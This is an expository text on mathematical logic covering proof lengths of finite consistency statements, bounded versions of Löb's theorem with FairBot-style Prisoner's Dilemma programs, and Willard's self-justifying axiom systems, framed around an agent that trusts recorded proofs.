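One builds Tr_n level by level. "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true, so the definition for one level uses the definition for the level below it more than once. If each use were a separate copy, the formula would at least double in length at every level and so grow exponentially. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, avoids this by rewriting each clause so that the lower definition occurs only once. In the simplest case, "P(a) and P(b)" becomes "for every z, if z is a or z is b, then P(z)". The formula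 Tr_n then has polynomial length, and so do T's proofs that Tr_n satisfies the truth conditions for the connectives and quantifiers.

Let ψ(x) be the statement that every formula in every proof of at most x symbols and depth at most n is true according to Tr_n. T proves ψ(0), and it proves ψ(x) → ψ(x+1), because T's axioms are true according to Tr_n and its rules preserve truth. Each of these proofs has polynomial length. T can then derive ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on up to ψ(n), one at a time. T also proves that 0=1 is not true according to Tr_n, so it proves that no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0=1.

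The argument in T covers all proofs of a given size together rather than one by one, and the work depends on how many steps lead up to n, not on the number of strings. The argument also doesn't use induction for ψ, a complicated formula, so it works even in a theory with very little induction.

The theorem covers theories that have finitely many axioms and are sequential, which means roughly that they can code any finite sequence of their objects. S^1_2 meets both conditions, according to Łełyk and Nicolai. So a reasoner confined to feasible arithmetic can prove Con_T(n) for its own theory T, using proofs of length polynomial in n, even though it cannot prove Con(T). Pudlák also proved the bound for some theories with infinitely many axioms, including PA and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory.

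In 1987 Pudlák brought the two bounds close together. He used ordinary logic with one extra rule, Rosser's C-rule, which lets a proof pass from "some x has the property φ" to φ(c), where c is a new name. For this logic, the shortest proof of Con_T(n) has at least a constant times n/(log n)² symbols. For sequential theories with finitely many axioms, it has at most a constant times n. Pudlák got the upper bound by shortening the proof in two ways. First, he showed that any contradiction of length n can be turned into one whose depth is at most about √n, so the proof only needs a truth definition for that depth. The basic facts about a truth definition for depth d take about d² symbols to prove, which is about n symbols when d is √n. Second, he replaced the n steps from ψ(0) to ψ(n) with a proof of about (log n)² symbols that builds up n from its binary digits.

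A short proof is of little use to an agent that cannot find it. In his later work on propositional logic, Pudlák distinguishes the existence of short proofs from the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm that writes them, and also asks whether S^1_2 can prove that the proofs exist. The construction above provides an algorithm because it follows the same pattern for every n, and its steps are string manipulations of the kind that S^1_2 can describe.

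### A bound of one million symbols

Suppose the log records n = 1,000,000. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,698,970 strings of that length, so nobody will ever prove Con_T(n) by checking them all.

The lower bounds are tiny by comparison. For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, n^(1/4) is about 32, n^(1/2) is 1,000, and n/(log n)² is about 2,500 with logarithms to base 2. But we can't really ignore the constants, because these results describe how proof length grows with n and may give no information about a particular n. They do not show that an agent would struggle to prove consistency for proofs of up to a million symbols.

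A polynomial upper bound on proof length still allows proofs too long to be practical. When n is a million, a bound of n² allows 10^12 symbols, about a terabyte at one byte per symbol. A bound of n³ allows a million terabytes, and a bound of n^10 allows far more than anyone could store. A large constant factor could make any of these much worse. But the bound does guarantee moderate growth. If the length grows as n³, doubling n multiplies it by eight, whereas doubling n squares the number of strings in the exhaustive search.

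The linear bound looks practical, but even with it, one would have to know the constant for the actual theory and proof system. In 1979, Friedman wanted concrete figures for systems close to mathematical practice, and in 2017 he still called the situation rather unclear.

The lower bound does matter for very large n. In 2018, Timothy Chow raised the example that PA has no proof of 0=1 shorter than 2^1000 symbols. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied with Pudlák's bound of n/(log n)². Again ignoring the constant, a proof of this statement in PA needs about 10^295 symbols, while a proof in PA + Con(PA) needs perhaps a few thousand, most of them to write down the number.

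PA can also prove in a few thousand symbols that a proof of Con_PA(2^1000) exists. Pudlák's argument is that either PA is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything, or it is consistent, in which case it can prove Con_PA(n) by checking all proofs of at most n symbols. PA can carry out this reasoning for all n at once. So, much as with its log, the agent can know that a sentence has a proof without having the proof. But here the agent hasn't lost anything, and it has no hope of finding the proof, since no computer could hold it.

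### Vouching for a stronger theory

The agent might also have log entries from a prover that uses a theory T stronger than the agent's own theory S. For example, the prover might work in set theory while the agent accepts only PA. The agent would then need proofs in S of Con_T(n).

Pudlák considers consistent theories that extend S^1_2 and whose axioms a computer can recognise in polynomial time. He conjectures that for every such theory S there is a theory T of the same kind for which no polynomial in n bounds the length of S's shortest proofs of Con_T(n). A stronger conjecture is that this holds for every such T that proves Con(S).

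Pudlák models the conjectures on a consequence of Gödel's theorem, that no single theory proves the consistency of all consistent theories. It seems less important to him that a theory cannot prove its own consistency, since such a proof would be useless to anyone who did not already believe the theory consistent. On this view, his polynomial upper bound does not conflict with the conjectures, because T's short proofs of its own consistency for proofs of limited length would not reassure someone who doubts T.

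Pudlák gives a plausibility argument for taking "T proves Con(S)" as the condition. Suppose R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n), and S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). If T had a contradiction of at most n symbols, S would have a polynomial-length proof of that fact. Together with the proof of Con_T(n) in S, this would give a contradiction in S of polynomial length, and R has polynomial-length proofs that S has no such contradiction. So R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n), which means the relation is transitive. Now suppose every theory T had polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements for T + Con(T). Then, by transitivity, every theory would have such proofs for all the theories reached by repeating that extension any finite number of times. Pudlák finds this implausible, but he says that the conjectures have no formal evidence behind them.

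A proof of either conjecture would also show that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate that can be checked quickly. "T has no contradiction of at most n symbols" is a claim of this kind, if we measure time against n, because a contradiction would certify that the claim is false. If NP and coNP were equal, true claims of this kind would have short certificates too. Pudlák shows that one could then build a single theory S whose axioms are such true claims with their certificates attached. S would have polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) for every consistent T in his class, so both conjectures would be false.

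The first conjecture would also explain why the upper bound needs a condition on the axioms. Take a theory T for which S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). For each number N, add to S the axiom that N does not code a proof of 0=1 in T. S already proves each of these axioms, so the new theory has the same theorems. But Pudlák shows that the new theory has no polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency statements, because they would lead to polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) in S. Whether a reasoner has short proofs of its own finite consistency statements may therefore depend on how it lists its axioms, as well as on what it believes.

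### Slow consistency

Pavel Hrubeš proved that a finitely axiomatised sequential theory S has short proofs of the limited-length consistency of some proper extensions of itself, so a theory's being stronger than S is not enough to rule out such proofs. Given any theory T in Pudlák's class that contains S, he constructs a true sentence φ that T does not prove, although S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_{S+φ}(n). His φ is an artificial sentence in the style of Rosser.

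Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, found a more natural example. Let IΣ_x be the part of PA that has induction only for formulas with at most x alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "there is". A proof in PA uses only finitely many induction axioms, so Con(PA) amounts to the claim that IΣ_x is consistent for every x. Slow consistency, which Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced, adds a condition:

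for every x, if the computation of F(x) halts, then IΣ_x is consistent.

F is a computable function that has a value for every input, but it grows so quickly that PA cannot prove this. Since F always has a value, the condition does not affect whether the slow consistency statement is true, but it greatly limits what PA can prove from the statement. PA does not prove slow consistency, and PA with slow consistency as an axiom still does not prove Con(PA). Proving Con(PA) requires iterating slow consistency ε₀ times, where ε₀ is the infinite ordinal that measures the strength of PA in Gentzen's consistency proof.

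Freund and Pakhomov show that, for each n, PA has a proof of length polynomial in n that PA plus slow consistency proves no contradiction in at most n symbols. The main step is to prove in IΣ_1 that, for every x, if F(x) halts, then PA plus slow consistency proves no contradiction in at most x symbols. For a particular n, PA then only has to prove that F(n) halts. It can do this for each n separately, though not for all n at once, and a careful version of Gentzen's methods keeps these proofs polynomial in length.

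This does not refute Pudlák's stronger conjecture, which concerns theories that prove Con(PA), because PA plus slow consistency does not prove Con(PA). The same method could not refute the conjecture either, since the general theorem fails if Con(PA) replaces slow consistency. The example shows that a reasoner can sometimes give short proofs of limited consistency for a theory strictly stronger than its own. In *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, Freund (2018) described the question of whether PA can do this for PA + Con(PA) as still "wide open".

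### A finitist who asks only for finite consistency

Chow considers what these conjectures would mean for Ulphia, an imaginary person with ultrafinitist leanings who doubts whether claims about numbers too large to handle mean anything. She doesn't find "PA is consistent" meaningful, but she does find "the shortest contradiction in PA has more than n symbols" meaningful, as long as n is of feasible size. If she accepts the principles of some theory S, then a proof of this second claim in S, with n near the limit of what anyone could write down, should convince her that it is pointless to look for a contradiction in PA.

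A proof in PA would not help her, because she doubts PA. S has to be weaker, perhaps a theory like S^1_2, and then Pudlák's conjectures apply. Chow argues that if the proofs of Con_PA(n) in S grow faster than any polynomial, any proof she can read will rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself. Even if someone showed her a proof of a billion symbols, she would still have to worry about contradictions of, say, a few thousand.

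The conjectures do not quite establish this for the sizes she cares about. A function can outgrow every polynomial and still be manageable for every n that comes up in practice. One example is n^(log log log n), whose exponent is only about 2.1 at n = 1,000,000, with logarithms to base 2. Drawing Chow's conclusion for proofs that fit on a computer would require lower bounds with explicit numbers, which the conjectures do not provide.

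### Using the lost proof

The agent with the log can first try using Con_T(n) itself. Suppose φ says that every number passes some feasible test, and the log correctly records that φ has a proof of n symbols. If a number k failed the test, T could prove this in a number of symbols polynomial in the number of digits of k. Combining that proof with the lost proof of φ would give a proof of a contradiction only somewhat longer than n symbols. So if the agent proves Con_T(N) for a suitable N above n, it can rule out failures among all numbers up to a certain number of digits.

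The agent cannot rule out failures of φ among larger numbers this way, because the proof of the resulting contradiction might have more than N symbols. Freund (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, makes essentially this objection to replacing Con(PA) with a series of finite statements, while discussing what are now called selector proofs. A selector proof is an algorithm that proves each statement in such a series, together with one finite proof that the algorithm always succeeds. Full consistency would give the agent φ for all numbers. But finite consistency may be enough for an agent that will only ever apply φ to numbers of a few hundred digits.

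But the agent can do better by using partial truth definitions directly. Pudlák's argument shows that every line of every proof of at most n symbols is true according to Tr_n, and this applies to φ just as it does to 0=1. Since T also has a polynomial-length proof that φ is equivalent to "φ is true according to Tr_n", it follows that T proves

□_n φ → φ

for every sentence φ of at most n symbols, in a proof whose length is polynomial in n. This works for sentences of any form, not only those that say every number passes a test. It also works whether or not φ has a proof, so the agent does not need to know the lost proof to construct it.

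So the agent may use the sentence, and the computation required grows polynomially with n instead of exponentially. The agent does most of this work only once, because after proving ψ(n) it can use it for every entry in the log with a bound of at most n. Each new entry then requires only the proof that φ is equivalent to its own truth. For a single entry, this method may save little computation over an intelligent search, or even require more, since an agent that remembers roughly how it found a proof will not try strings at random. The case for the method is much stronger when the log has thousands of entries.

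The agent also has to get the premise □_n φ from outside T. If the agent still had the proof of φ, it could prove □_n φ in T using polynomially many symbols. Without that proof, it has to rely on its own record that φ was proved, and no theorem about T can rule out that the record is corrupted.

If the entries come from a stronger theory T, the agent needs a similar principle for T. Pudlák formulates one for Σ^b_1 statements, which say that some number of limited size passes a feasible test. Under this principle, if a proof in T of at most n binary digits establishes such a statement about a number of at most n digits, the statement is true. If S can construct proofs of this principle in polynomial time, it can also use individual instances of T's general theorems of this kind. When T proves "every x has the property φ", S can construct a proof of φ(m) in time polynomial in the number of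 digits of m. But the principle implies finite consistency for T, so if Pudlák's first conjecture is right, for every S there is some T for which S has no polynomial-length proofs of the principle. An agent faced with such a T can take Con(T) as a new axiom, which shortens the proof of Con_T(n) to about log n symbols, but it is then trusting T without having proved even the finite consistency statements it needs.

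## Löb's theorem for provers with limited proof length

Real agents only look for proofs up to some length, but this limit doesn't by itself remove the problem Löb's theorem raises, even though T proves □_n φ → φ for every sentence φ and every fixed n. In the post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, an agent examines only a fixed, enormous number of theorems before it acts, and the reasoning it uses to approve weaker agents still fails for a copy of itself.

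The proofs of □_n φ → φ can get longer as n grows. An agent would usually prefer one argument that covers every n, or at least an argument much shorter than the proofs it shows to be reliable. A bounded version of Löb's theorem applies to both kinds of argument.

### Critch's theorem

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, replaces the single sentence φ with a formula p(k) that has one free variable. For example, p(k) might state that a program with a search limit of k symbols will halt with a certain output. A computable function f sets a length bound for each k. The theorem is:

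If T ⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)) for some k₁, then T ⊢ ∀k > k̂ p(k) for some k̂.

If T has a single proof that, for every large k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then T proves p(k) for every large k.

Critch assumes that T can represent every computable function, as PA can, that it can write the number k in on the order of log k symbols, and that its proofs may introduce abbreviations. He measures length in characters, because a proof of three lines may still be too long for any computer to store. The proof uses four properties of □_n, where O(log k) stands for some fixed multiple of log k:

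- Necessitation. If φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then T ⊢ □_n φ.
- Combination. T ⊢ □_a(φ → ψ) → (□_b φ → □_{a+b+c} ψ), where the constant c does not depend on φ or ψ.
- Substitution. If T ⊢ ∀k φ(k), then T ⊢ ∀k □_{O(log k)} φ(k).
- Inner necessitation. T ⊢ □_n φ → □_{E(n)} □_n φ.

Apart from substitution, these are the derivability conditions D1 to D3 with proof lengths added. The function E, which Critch calls the proof expansion function, bounds the length needed to prove that a proof exists. It plays the same role as h in Friedman's lower bound.

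The theorem also requires f to grow fast enough that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(c log k). If E is linear, f only has to grow faster than log k, as f(k) = k does.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) restates the theorem for linear E, but its definition only requires f(k) to exceed some positive multiple of log k. This condition is too weak. Without abbreviations, a proof of p(k) must contain k written out, which takes about log k binary digits. If f(k) were half of log k, no proof of p(k) could be short enough, and T could prove this. The theorem's hypothesis would then hold for any formula containing k, even k ≠ k.

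### The proof, with lengths

The proof uses a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) becomes negligible compared with f(k). If f(k) = k and E is linear, g(k) = (log k)² works. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable gives a formula ψ(k) that satisfies step 1. Steps 1 to 5 hold for every k, and the later steps hold for every sufficiently large k.

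1. T ⊢ ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)).
2. T ⊢ □_{O(log k)} (ψ(k) → (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k))), from step 1 by substitution.
3. T ⊢ □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{g(k)+O(log k)} (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)), by combination.
4. T ⊢ □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{E(g(k))} □_{g(k)} ψ(k), by inner necessitation.
5. T ⊢ □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{g(k)+E(g(k))+O(log k)} p(k), from steps 3 and 4 by combination.
6. T ⊢ □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{f(k)} p(k), because f(k) is eventually larger than the bound in step 5.
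7. T ⊢ □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k), by the hypothesis of the theorem.
8. T ⊢ ψ(k), from steps 1 and 7.
9. T ⊢ □_{g(k)} ψ(k), because substituting k into the proof of step 8 takes O(log k) symbols, which is eventually less than g(k).
10. T ⊢ p(k), from steps 7 and 9.

These are the same ten steps as in the unbounded proof, with two extra conditions on length. Step 6 requires f to be large compared with E(g(k)), and step 9 requires g to be large compared with log k. Together, these conditions give the growth requirement on f.

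T itself must prove the inequality used in step 6. This is routine for familiar functions such as k and (log k)², but an inequality between two computable functions can be true without being provable in T. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls the condition that T proves the inequality "internal domination" and poses establishing it for a specific system as part of an open problem.

### The cost of checking a proof inside T

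Critch expects E to be linear for practical theorem provers. If each line of a proof records which earlier lines it uses, checking the line mostly means comparing strings, which takes time proportional to their length. This estimates a computer's running time, but the theorem requires a bound on the length of formal proofs in T.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, replace the estimate with a proved bound. They use the theory S, which is PA plus two constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and measure a proof's length by counting every symbol. They then prove the case f(k) = k of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They prove that a polynomial of degree 16 is enough for E, rather than assuming that E is linear. That part takes about 96,000 of the project's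 159,000 lines. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean's checker verifies every proof, so a reader mainly has to trust the checker, the logic library that the project builds on, and ten definitions.

A polynomial bound suffices because the argument applies inner necessitation only to very short proofs. If g(k) = (log k)², then E(g(k)) is about (log k)^32, and k eventually exceeds every power of log k.

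The condition in step 6 may hold reliably only when k is very large. If E(n) were exactly n^16, step 6 would require k to be larger than (log k)^16, since g(k) has to exceed log k. k stays above that only from about 3 × 10^32 onwards, and no computer could store a proof of that length. Checking may take far less than the proved bound, and with a linear E the threshold could be quite small, but Duclaux and colleagues do not compute a value for it. Levine asks for an explicit value, and suggests starting with a weak system and tabulating the smallest limits at which the effect appears.

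### What a search limit of n allows

T can prove □_n φ → φ for every n without contradicting the bounded form of Löb's theorem, because Critch's hypothesis requires a single proof that covers every n. For example, let φ be 0=1, so that these conditionals amount to the finite consistency statements Con_T(n). T can prove each of these statements but has no single proof of them all, since such a proof would establish Con(T). *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that it would also make the proofs of Con_T(n) shorter than Friedman's lower bound allows.

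The ten steps also give a lower bound for any single sentence φ and number n. Suppose T proves □_n φ → φ in m symbols. We replace p(k) with φ, f(k) with n, and g(k) with a number slightly above m. If we ignore the symbols needed to write φ and n, step 6 works as long as m + E(m) is at most n. T then proves φ in about m + E(m) symbols.

If T does not prove φ, then m + E(m) must be larger than n. So if E is linear, any proof of □_n φ → φ needs at least cn symbols, for some constant c > 0. If E(m) is m^16, the proof needs at least about n^(1/16) symbols. When φ is 0=1, this is Friedman's lower bound again.

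This also limits how much the agent with the log can shorten its proofs. Suppose the shortest proof of φ has n symbols, and the log records n. If T could prove □_n φ → φ in m symbols, with m + E(m) well below n, T would also have a proof of φ shorter than n symbols, which is impossible. So if E is linear, a proof that the entry is trustworthy can be shorter than the lost proof by at most a constant factor.

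The agent therefore saves resources mainly by avoiding the search. Levine poses a closely related open problem about the ordinary, unbounded □: if □φ → φ has a proof with k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of φ be?

An agent that never looks at proofs of more than n symbols can prove that somewhat shorter proofs are reliable. For instance, if proofs of □_j φ → φ have about j³ symbols, an agent with a limit of 10^18 can prove that proofs of up to a million symbols are reliable. To do the same for all proofs within its own limit, it would need a proof of Con_T(n) with at most about n symbols, and Duclaux and colleagues say it is an open question whether such proofs exist. Pudlák's linear upper bound doesn't settle the question, because it allows an unspecified constant factor and covers theories with finitely many axioms, whereas PA has infinitely many.

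Proving that a proof search failed can take nearly as many symbols as the search allowed, or more. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If AntiBot found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the theory would have proved something false. So if the theory is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols. A proof that the search failed would yield a proof of this sentence in a few more lines, so it must be nearly k symbols long or longer.

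### FairBot

Critch wanted the theorem for programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his version, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect. Critch's programs, however, can read each other's source code before choosing.

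FairBot_k searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and it is named DupocBot in the Lean formalization.

When FairBot_k plays against a copy of itself, each copy seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so one expects both searches to run out and both programs to defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, and after five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted defection.

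Both copies cooperate once k is large enough. Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k", and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k will find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. T can prove this for all k from the program's definition. So T proves □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k, and by Critch's theorem it proves p(k) for all large k. Substituting a particular large k gives a proof of O(log k) symbols, which is within the search limit, so each copy finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

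Two FairBots can cooperate even if their code differs, because each reasons about what the other does. Moshe Tennenholtz had earlier described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect. Critch proves mutual cooperation for any two programs in a broad class. Each program must cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, and its search limit must increase suitably with the length of the opponent's code.

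A search for a proof can take a long time even when the proof's length is bounded. Critch and colleagues' programs try strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. They point out that the order doesn't affect the theorem. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. The paper leaves open whether a general-purpose search could find that proof on an ordinary computer.

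### Proofs that make themselves true

T proves □_k p(k) → p(k) only because FairBot's code makes the program cooperate when it finds the proof. This does not require assuming that T's proofs are sound in general, so FairBot is not an example of an agent that benefits from trusting its own proofs. Critch contrasts this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, which no program can make true by finding a proof of it. If T proved "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", Löb's theorem would give a proof of the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

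The theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues define another program, CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will defect. Although this sounds more generous than FairBot, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other when k is large. Let p(k) be the statement "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". A short proof of p(k) would again make p(k) true, so by the theorem such a proof exists for large k, and both copies find it and defect.

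Even people who know the theorem well can misjudge its effects. Critch and colleagues also define a program, DIMCID(k), that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it defects against every program, including one that always cooperates, although Critch and colleagues say it cooperates with that program. A proof that DIMCID(k) defects would also prove the conditional, because the "if" part would be false. DIMCID(k) would find this proof and defect, whatever its opponent does.

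If T is sound, it proves only true statements about the opponent, so FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If T instead proved a contradiction in somewhat fewer than k symbols, FairBot_k could prove that any opponent cooperates, and it would cooperate even with a program that always defects. Two copies of FairBot_k would still cooperate with each other, so their cooperation is not evidence that T is sound.

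An agent cannot consistently obtain general self-trust by adopting Critch's hypothesis as an axiom for every formula p(k), with □_k referring to the enlarged theory. The theorem applies to the enlarged theory too, so that theory would prove every p(k) for large k, including k ≠ k.

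## Theories weak enough to assert their own consistency

A reasoner can run into the same trouble with a much more modest axiom than Critch's hypothesis. Suppose the agent takes its theory T and adds one sentence:

No proof of 0=1 exists from the axioms of T together with this axiom.

As Stephen Kleene noticed in 1938, the diagonal lemma lets an arithmetical sentence refer to itself, so we can add to T an axiom saying that T together with this same axiom is consistent. Call the enlarged theory T*. Unlike Con(T), the new axiom covers all the proofs of T*, so the agent would not need a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂. But if T contains PA, then T* has recognisable axioms, includes enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem to apply, and proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent even if every axiom of T is true.

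Dan Willard looked for exceptions to the second incompleteness theorem in a series of papers beginning in 1993. In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Willard (2020) calls a theory self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. The second condition is the hard one, since every inconsistent theory proves its own consistency.

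### Multiplication as a relation

Willard's best-known systems prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two numbers have a product. In logicians' terms, addition is provably total and multiplication is not. The language has no symbol for multiplication. It does have integer division, which discards the remainder, and Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, uses it to define "x times y is z" for x and y above zero:

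z/x = y and (z−1)/x < y

For 3 and 4, the number 12 meets both conditions, because 12/3 is 4 and 11/3 rounds down to 3. The number 13 fails the second. The theory can check any three numbers this way, and can prove general laws such as "if x times y is z, then y times x is z".

Without total multiplication, the usual proof of Gödel's theorem fails at the derivability conditions. D2 requires joining two proofs, and joining two strings roughly multiplies their codes. With addition alone, the theory can only prove that there are numbers up to a fixed multiple of those it already has, which allows strings longer by a fixed number of digits. D3 requires a second proof, showing that the first exists, and this second proof is longer than the first by far more than a fixed number of digits. So the theory cannot show that the second proof exists, and step 5 of Löb's derivation, □λ → □□λ, cannot be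 used.

Willard illustrates the difference in growth with two sequences that start at 2. In one, each number is the previous number added to itself, and in the other it is the previous number multiplied by itself. After ten steps the first sequence reaches 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, and the second reaches 2^1024, which has 1,025. Defining either number takes 11 short sentences. The larger number has about 93 digits per sentence, enough to encode its own definition, but the smaller has only about one. According to Willard, every proof of a version of Gödel's second theorem uses a number that encodes its own definition, and addition alone grows too slowly to produce one. He presents this as the intuition behind a long proof he published in 2005.

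### Two kinds of proof

Whether a theory without total multiplication can safely assert its own consistency also depends on what counts as a proof. Hilbert-style proofs start from axioms and use modus ponens, the rule that infers ψ from φ and φ → ψ. A semantic tableau proof of ψ starts by assuming ¬ψ and breaks sentences into parts, branching at each "or", until every branch contains some sentence and its negation. For example, to prove B from the axioms "A or B" and ¬A, one assumes ¬B and splits "A or B" into two branches. One branch contains A, which contradicts ¬A, and the other contains B, which contradicts ¬B.

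Tableau and Hilbert-style systems prove the same theorems, so "there is no tableau proof of 0=1" and "there is no Hilbert-style proof of 0=1" are true of exactly the same theories. But a Hilbert-style system has modus ponens, which lets one prove a lemma once and then reuse it. Tableaux have no such rule, and their proofs can be enormously longer. A theory that cannot prove that very large numbers exist may therefore be unable to derive the second statement from the first, so it is much safer for the theory to assert only the first.

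For Hilbert-style proofs, Gödel's theorem applies to any theory that proves that every number has a successor, along with the basic facts about successor and the usual laws of addition and multiplication, treated as relations. Willard credits this result to Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay, who built on methods of Edward Nelson and of Wilkie and Paris. Solovay told Willard his version by telephone in 1994 and never published it.

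The method uses a definable cut, which is a formula J(x) for which T proves J(0), proves J(x) → J(x+1), and proves that J holds of every number below any number that satisfies it. T then proves J(n) for each particular n, though it may not prove that J holds of all numbers. The formula ψ(x) that Pudlák used to prove finite consistency behaves this way. With a suitable J, any two numbers in the cut have a sum and a product, so T can carry out Gödel's argument inside the cut even though multiplication may not be total outside it. Modus ponens keeps the proofs short enough for this to work.

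The results of Wilkie and Paris also show how hard it is to prove Hilbert-style consistency. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, cites their theorem that a theory with induction for bounded formulas and a total exponential function still cannot prove the Hilbert-style consistency of Robinson arithmetic. Tableau consistency is easier to prove, at least within a cut. Pudlák proved that essentially every theory with finitely many axioms has a cut that it can prove contains no tableau proof of 0=1. The cut contains every number anyone could write down, but the theory cannot prove that it contains all numbers.

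Willard classifies theories by which of three operations they prove total: successor, addition and multiplication. His labels are NS for none, S for successor, A for successor and addition, and M for all three.

| Provably total operations | Kind of proof | Can a consistent theory assert its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| None (NS) | Hilbert-style | Some can |
| Successor (S), or successor and addition (A) | Hilbert-style | No, given the usual laws of arithmetic |
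| Successor and addition (A) | Tableau | Some can |
| Successor and addition (A) | Tableau with excluded middle as axioms | No, given the usual laws of arithmetic |
| Successor, addition and multiplication (M) | Hilbert-style | No, given the usual laws of arithmetic |
| Successor, addition and multiplication (M) | Tableau | Most cannot |
| All three, but with no axiom that they are total | Herbrand | Some can |

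The negative result for theories of type M with tableau proofs extends work by Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski. A Herbrand proof, in the last row, replaces each "there is" in the axioms with a function symbol and then gives finitely many instances that contradict one another. Such proofs can be exponentially longer than tableau proofs, so Willard doubts that the exception has much practical or philosophical importance.

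An agent that does not assume every number has a successor can assert that even its Hilbert-style proofs are consistent, but it can no longer prove that there is no largest number.

### Excluded middle as an axiom

The fourth row of the table is Willard's 2020 result about the law of excluded middle, the schema φ ∨ ¬φ. Ordinary tableau proofs can derive every instance of this schema, so listing the instances as logical axioms adds no theorems, but it makes Willard's systems inconsistent.

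The new axioms shorten proofs. Suppose the agent has tableau proofs of φ and φ → ψ and wants to prove ψ. It assumes ¬ψ, writes down φ ∨ ¬φ, and splits this into two branches. On the φ branch, it copies the proof of φ → ψ, which leads to a contradiction with ¬ψ. On the ¬φ branch, it copies the proof of φ. The new proof is about as long as the two old ones combined, so the agent has in effect recovered modus ponens. The theorem of Pudlák and Solovay then applies, and the axiom asserting consistency becomes false.

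Willard also looked for exactly where the exception disappears. It survives if excluded middle is added only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. It disappears if excluded middle is added for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y", followed by a bounded formula. He conjectures that it survives for the sentences in between, those of the form "every number passes the test A", but has no proof. His systems can also let tableau proofs reuse lemmas of the form "every number passes the test A" or "some number passes the test A". If the lemmas can have one more alternation of quantifiers, a theory that proves addition total cannot assert its own consistency.

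### What the reasoner keeps and what it loses

Willard's construction can start from any theory whose axioms are true. Take PA, rewritten in his language, and call the resulting theory W. It has four groups of axioms:

1. Axioms for 0, 1, addition and doubling, with which W can write any number n above 1 in fewer than about 3 log n symbols.
2. A finite list of axioms from which every true sentence with only bounded quantifiers follows.
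3. For each sentence φ of the form "every number passes the test A", the axiom "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ".
4. The self-referential axiom that W, including this axiom, never proves both a sentence of that form and its negation.

Willard proved that if PA's axioms are true, W is consistent for tableau proofs, with or without the simpler kind of reusable lemma.

The third group lets W prove every theorem of PA of the form "every number passes the test A". These theorems include much of number theory. For example, PA proves that for every x above zero there is a prime greater than x and at most 2x. W can express this with its doubling function and a bounded quantifier, so W proves that there is no largest prime. If φ is 0=1, the third group also lets W prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

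W loses theorems that require larger numbers to exist. It can compute the square of any particular number, because the second group settles every such calculation, but it cannot prove that every number has a square or that every string can be written twice in a row. More generally, W cannot prove that an algorithm always has an output if the output can be longer than the input by more than a fixed number of digits, as is the case for many ordinary polynomial-time algorithms.

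S^1_2, the theory corresponding to polynomial time, is of type M because it proves multiplication and the even faster-growing smash function total. It therefore can't consistently include the self-referential axiom for Hilbert-style proofs, and Willard's results make the tableau version unpromising too. Simply dropping these functions from S^1_2 isn't an option, because they are needed to formalize reasoning about its own proofs. W can assert its own consistency, but it can't formalize much of the ordinary reasoning about proofs that would make the assertion useful.

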